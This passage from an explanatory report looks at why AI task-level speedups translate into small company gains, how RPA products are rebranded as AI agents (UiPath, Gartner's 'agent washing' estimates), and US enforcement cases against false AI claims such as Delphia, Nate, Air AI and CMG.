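AI developers also report how much faster their own staff have become. METR notes that Anthropic based two such reports on surveys of fewer than 20 people and another on an internal poll of 130. It suspects that respondents included jobs they would never have done without AI, which would inflate the speedup. Employees at these companies also know the models unusually well, many write software, where AI is strongest, and they don't have to connect a new tool to someone else's records. Large gains there show what the models can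 do in favourable conditions, and an insurer or a hospital shouldn't expect the same.

### From a faster task to a better profit

Large gains on tasks and small gains in companies can both be true, because each step between them shrinks the number. Suppose a company has sales of £100 million, staff costs of £30 million and a profit of £10 million. The tool halves the time needed for tasks that take up 20% of a typical employee's week:

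1. An employee who uses it saves 10% of her time.
2. Only 40% of employees use it, so staff as a whole save 4%.
3. Half of the saved time becomes lower costs, which makes 2% of staff costs, or £600,000.
4. The tool costs £300,000 a year, so profit rises by £300,000.

A study of the task would find that AI doubles the speed of the work, but the company saves only 2% of its labour, which is easy to miss in company-wide statistics. Profit still rises by 3%, so a gain too small to notice in output per employee can be worthwhile. The company would need a much larger saving to count as one of McKinsey's high performers, even though nothing had gone wrong.

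Current usage makes the first two steps even smaller. American employees told Yotzov and colleagues that they used AI for about 1.8 hours a week. If AI doubled their speed during that time, it would save them 1.8 hours, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If only half of the saved time became useful work, the gain would be 2.25%. These figures aren't far from the 3% time savings in Denmark.

Work that AI doesn't speed up can also limit the benefit. If programmers write code twice as fast but the same two people review it, new features wait in a longer queue. Cho and colleagues, who work mostly at Samsung, argue that such organisational factors are as important as the model. They score how well a company's structure and its incentives support AI, each from 0 to 1, and multiply the two scores. If both are 0.7, the company gets about half the possible benefit. Nobody has measured these scores, so the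 formula only illustrates how two moderate problems can combine into a large one.

Reorganisation raises several of the steps at once, since a company that removes the review queue gets more from every user. Delay is therefore a reasonable explanation for missing returns at companies that are actually changing how they work. Economists disagree widely about the size of the eventual effect. Yotzov and colleagues cite one estimate that AI will add at most 0.66% to American productivity over ten years and another that it could add 1.5 percentage points every year.

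### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

The factory survey covers 2021, the Danish records end in December 2024, and METR's first trial ended in June 2025. McKinsey's latest survey responses date from May and June 2026, and AI developers have released stronger models since then. Workers who told METR in spring 2026 that AI doubled the value of their work put the gain a year earlier at only 30%. Their estimates are unreliable, but a study of programmers from early 2025 is a poor guide to what programmers can do with AI now.

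Findings about organisations should stay true for longer than findings about models, because a better model doesn't shorten a queue for approvals. But a model that can do a whole job may let a company skip some of the reorganisation that a weaker tool would have required. A new model can also make recent work obsolete, for example when a team has spent six months designing checks for mistakes that the model no longer makes. If companies have to keep redesigning their work, their hidden investment will keep growing and the dip will last longer.

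Like the J-curve, the age of a study can become a convenient excuse, since there will always be a newer model than the one tested. The best remedy is to ask the same people the same question repeatedly. In early 2025, British executives in one of the panels that Yotzov and colleagues used said they expected AI to raise their productivity by 1.5% within three years. By the turn of the year they expected 1.9%, and their own weekly use of AI had risen from 0.9 hours to 1.4. The researchers plan to repeat the surveys twice a year, so in early 2028 they can compare the first forecast with the executives' own reports.

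## Why the cycle starts again: renamed products and false AI claims

Companies that are disappointed with one kind of automation software often buy the next kind, and the disappointment can help to sell it. Suppose the building-supplies company built ten RPA robots a few years ago and lost money on the last four. By 2026 several things may have happened, none of which requires anyone to be dishonest:

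- The vendor has added a language model that drafts emails, and now sells the same robots as an "agentic finance platform".
- The manager who built the robots has left for a larger company, which hired her because she had led an automation programme. Her successor doesn't know why the work stalled.
- The board has set aside money for AI agents and none for RPA, so a team that only needs its robots repaired asks for agents.
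- An internal review has concluded that the robots were too rigid.

The review is partly right, since changes to screens do break robots. But the last four lost money mainly because the processes were too small. An agent may cope with the changed screens, but it would still save little on such small processes. A company that blames only the old technology will probably repeat its other mistakes with the new one.

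In the 1980s Drew McDermott imagined researchers dropping the words "artificial intelligence" from their project names to escape the field's reputation. Vendors now do the opposite, adding "AI" to the names of products that predate the boom.

### UiPath after the RPA boom

UiPath, founded in Bucharest, became known for selling RPA. It listed in New York in 2021 at a valuation of $35 billion, according to The Next Web's *UiPath shares rebound as Wall Street warms to its AI-agent pivot* (2026). Its revenue had grown 81% the previous year, to $608 million, so investors were paying about $58 per dollar of annual sales.

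By July 2026 UiPath was worth about $6 billion. It had just reported revenue of $418 million for the three months to April, up 17% on a year earlier, and its first operating profit in a first quarter, $28 million. Its market value was less than four times its annual sales at that rate. The company had become much larger and more profitable while losing more than four-fifths of its value.

In September, UiPath's share price and sales again moved in opposite directions, with the shares falling by 16.4% in a day although revenue for the next quarter rose by 13.4%, more than analysts had expected. StockStory's *Why UiPath (PATH) Stock Is Falling Today* (2026) attributes the fall to investors' high expectations of companies linked to AI. UiPath's managers said that customers were taking longer to decide as they weighed rule-based against AI-based automation. Excitement about agents may have delayed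 some sales of the older product, and perhaps of the newer one too.

Growth slowed to 12% in the quarter to October, while operating profit reached $80 million (Dina, 2026, *UiPath ARR to pass $2B as AI needs ‘exactness, governance, and trust’*). Existing customers were spending 8% more than a year earlier. This suggests many still found the software worth paying for, although price rises can also raise this figure, and an average can hide customers who left.

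The share price and sales figures do not measure how useful the robots are. A robot that copied invoices correctly in 2021 did the same work after its maker's value fell to $6 billion. The 2021 valuation mostly reflected hopes about future sales, so it was poor evidence that RPA would suit a particular company, and the later fall is equally poor evidence that RPA had failed.

UiPath now wants to be the layer through which large companies deploy and supervise AI agents, including those made by Anthropic and OpenAI. It has changed more than its name for the product, having bought WorkFusion, which makes agents for checking financial crime, and launched Cartographer, a tool that maps how a company's processes actually run. Undocumented procedures were one of the reasons RPA programmes stalled, so Cartographer could help if it works well. Investors' main doubt is whether companies will still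 need a separate automation vendor once agents can write and run software themselves. Bank of America's analysts called UiPath a "show-me" story, while Needham's recommended the shares.

Some of UiPath's evidence is weaker than it sounds. Its chief executive, Daniel Dines, said in September that 18 of the company's 20 largest deals that quarter included AI. A contract for 200 ordinary robots and one AI feature could count towards the 18. UiPath also paid Forrester to survey automation leaders, as Blue Prism had paid for its return figures. *Harness The Potential Of Agentic Automation At Your Organization* offers the survey results in exchange for the reader's contact details.

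### Agent washing

"Agent washing" means selling an older product, such as a chatbot or an RPA robot, as an AI agent without giving it substantial new abilities. A vendor could use the name "accounts payable agent" for a chatbot that explains why an invoice doesn't match its purchase order, a robot that puts the invoice on a list for a clerk, or an agent that resolves the discrepancy itself.

In June 2025 Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of companies claiming to sell AI agents really did. That would be about 6.5% of 2,000 companies, or 2.6% of 5,000. Gartner's announcement didn't name the vendors, give an exact total or say what test a vendor had to pass, so outsiders can't check it. The estimate has some value as the impression of analysts who see many product demonstrations.

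The same announcement contained both Gartner's forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects and a poll of 3,412 people who had attended a Gartner webinar in January 2025. Of these, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents, 42% had invested conservatively, 8% had invested nothing, and the rest were waiting or unsure. The poll didn't ask about cancellations, so it can't be the source of the 40%, and Gartner didn't explain how it arrived at that number.

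Gartner's hopeful forecasts are just as hard to check. In June it predicted that 33% of business software applications would include agents by 2028. Two months later Gartner (2025) predicted that "up to 40%" would include agents built for particular tasks by 2026. Gartner may have counted different things in the two forecasts, or it may have raised its estimate. The words "up to", which the announcement's headline left out, also make the August forecast almost impossible to prove wrong, because any share below 40% fits it.

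A vendor can add an agent to an application without any customer using it, so these forecasts could come true even if many projects are cancelled. They could also come true amid widespread agent washing if Gartner accepted vendors' own descriptions of their products.

In 2025 Gartner said that models weren't mature enough to achieve complex business goals on their own. That judgement is out of date, because agents have since become much more capable. Gartner also recommended agents for tasks that need decisions, ordinary automation for routine work and assistants for looking things up, which is still sensible advice.

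### When a claim about AI breaks the law

American law treats some exaggeration as fraud or deception. Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about material facts, whether through false statements or omissions. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Suppose a startup tells investors that its agent approves 70% of invoices without human help. The error is unlikely to be material if the true figure is 69%, but it is material if the true figure is 5%. For the most serious fraud charges, the authorities must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

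The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, uses a different test. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice, whether or not the seller intended to deceive them. The FTC also expects a seller to have evidence for a factual claim before making it, so a vendor can break the law with a claim that later turns out to be true.

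The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, brought two early cases against investment advisers. SEC (2024) found that Delphia claimed from 2019 to 2023 that its AI used client data to predict which companies would succeed, although it had no such capability. It also found that Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, both without admitting or denying the findings.

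The criminal case over Nate, a shopping app, involves much larger sums. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million, and Nate told investors that its AI could complete a purchase on any shopping website. In April 2025 prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the app automated "effectively zero percent" of purchases. Hundreds of contractors in the Philippines allegedly completed the orders by hand, and in 2021 Saniger had engineers build conventional bots to help them. The SEC filed a parallel civil case. Prosecutors stressed that the charges were accusations and that Saniger was presumed innocent.

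The FTC began "Operation AI Comply" in September 2024 with cases against five companies: DoNotPay, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine and Rytr (EPIC, *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems*, 2024). DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer", allegedly without testing whether it matched a human lawyer, and agreed to pay $193,000. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) points out that four of the five cases concerned deceptive marketing of a kind the FTC had always pursued, especially get-rich-quick schemes.

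The Rytr case went further, because Rytr sold a writing tool that its users could use to deceive people. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) explains that the FTC reopened the settled case in December 2025 and cancelled its order, criticising the theory behind it as too broad. The FTC still pursues companies that supply others with deceptive sales material.

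Small businesses were the main victims in the case against Air AI. FTC (2025) alleged that the company had sold "conversational AI" as a replacement for customer service staff and promised buyers large earnings and refunds. Some customers lost as much as $250,000. In March 2026, Air AI and its owners accepted an $18 million judgment and a ban on selling business opportunities. The FTC suspended all but $50,000 of the judgment because they couldn't pay it.

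In May 2026 the FTC accused CMG Media Corporation and two smaller firms of selling advertisers an AI tool called "Active Listening", which supposedly picked up relevant conversations through people's smart devices. The FTC alleged that the tool didn't exist and that the companies were reselling email lists at a large markup. The three companies agreed to pay a total of $930,000. The FTC's orders against them became final in August and last for 20 years, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*.

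DLA Piper counts the CMG case as the FTC's thirteenth over false AI claims since 2024, and says seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone. The two counts must use different definitions, so neither is a good measure of whether false claims are becoming more common.

The SEC's enforcement totals also don't show whether companies that exaggerate their use of AI face less risk, because they don't separate out AI cases. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) shows enforcement actions of all kinds falling from 583 in the 2024 fiscal year to 348 in 2026. The SEC's head of enforcement said this autumn that his staff were looking for companies that fail to disclose their AI use properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*.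 Investors have filed several lawsuits of their own this year.

### What the law leaves alone

These cases mostly involve products that barely existed or earnings that buyers had little hope of getting. Much of the exaggeration in software marketing is legal. The table applies the rules to statements a fictional vendor might make about its invoice tool.

| Statement | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
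| "Our agent approves invoices without human help", when contractors approve them | False statement of fact |
| "Our agent saves clerks two hours a day", when the vendor has only asked users to guess | Risky, because the evidence is weak |
| "Our agent will handle most invoices by 2028" | Usually lawful if the vendor believes it and has some basis for it |
| "The future of finance" | Lawful, because nobody could prove it true or false |
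| "One customer cut its invoice costs by 60%", when most customers saved little | Lawful as a report of one case, but not if the advertisement implies that the result is typical |

Since 1995, securities law has given listed companies a defence against investors' lawsuits over forecasts that they label as forecasts and accompany with meaningful warnings. The defence doesn't apply to cases brought by the SEC, and it doesn't cover a vendor's promises to customers, as the Air AI case illustrates.

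Under FTC guidance on testimonials, if an advertisement relies on one customer's results, the seller needs evidence that others can expect something similar, or should say what they can expect. But a vendor can invite its 15 happiest customers to speak at a conference without saying how many others gave up. A commissioned ROI study that explains its assumptions is also hard to attack as false, even if they are generous.

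The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory programme that reviews American advertising, has objected to companies advertising AI features before releasing them, staging demonstrations the product can't reliably match, or basing productivity claims on users' perceptions. Fleischaker notes that its decisions don't have the force of law, although regulators and claimants' lawyers refer to them.

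### Testing whether a new label means a new product

A new name can come with a real improvement, as it did when ERP revived much of the old plan for a total management information system. AI agents can also handle cases that no RPA rule anticipated. A buyer who dismisses every new label as marketing will miss these improvements.

The best test is to give the old and new products the same task and the same data. The building-supplies company could pick 200 past invoices at random, without leaving out awkward ones, and run both products on a copy of its records. Clerks would check the results without knowing which product produced them. The vendor shouldn't see the invoices beforehand, because it could tune its product to them. In this invented example, each invoice a product passes to a clerk costs £5 to handle, and each wrong payment costs £100 to put right.

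| | Old robot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices completed correctly | 120 | 164 |
| Invoices passed to a clerk | 79 (£395) | 33 (£165) |
| Wrong payments | 1 (£100) | 3 (£300) |
| Running cost | £6 | £40 |
| Total cost | £501 | £505 |

The agent is clearly a different product, because it completes 44 more invoices, but it isn't yet a better purchase, because the cost of its extra mistakes cancels out the savings in clerks' time. If a wrong payment cost only £50, the agent would be about £100 cheaper. The gap between one mistake and three could easily be chance, so the company would need results from a few thousand invoices before relying on that difference.

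The company should also change something during the test, such as the name of a field on the payment screen. If the new product stops at the renamed field, as the old one does, and passes the same invoices to a clerk, the vendor has probably changed little except the product's name.
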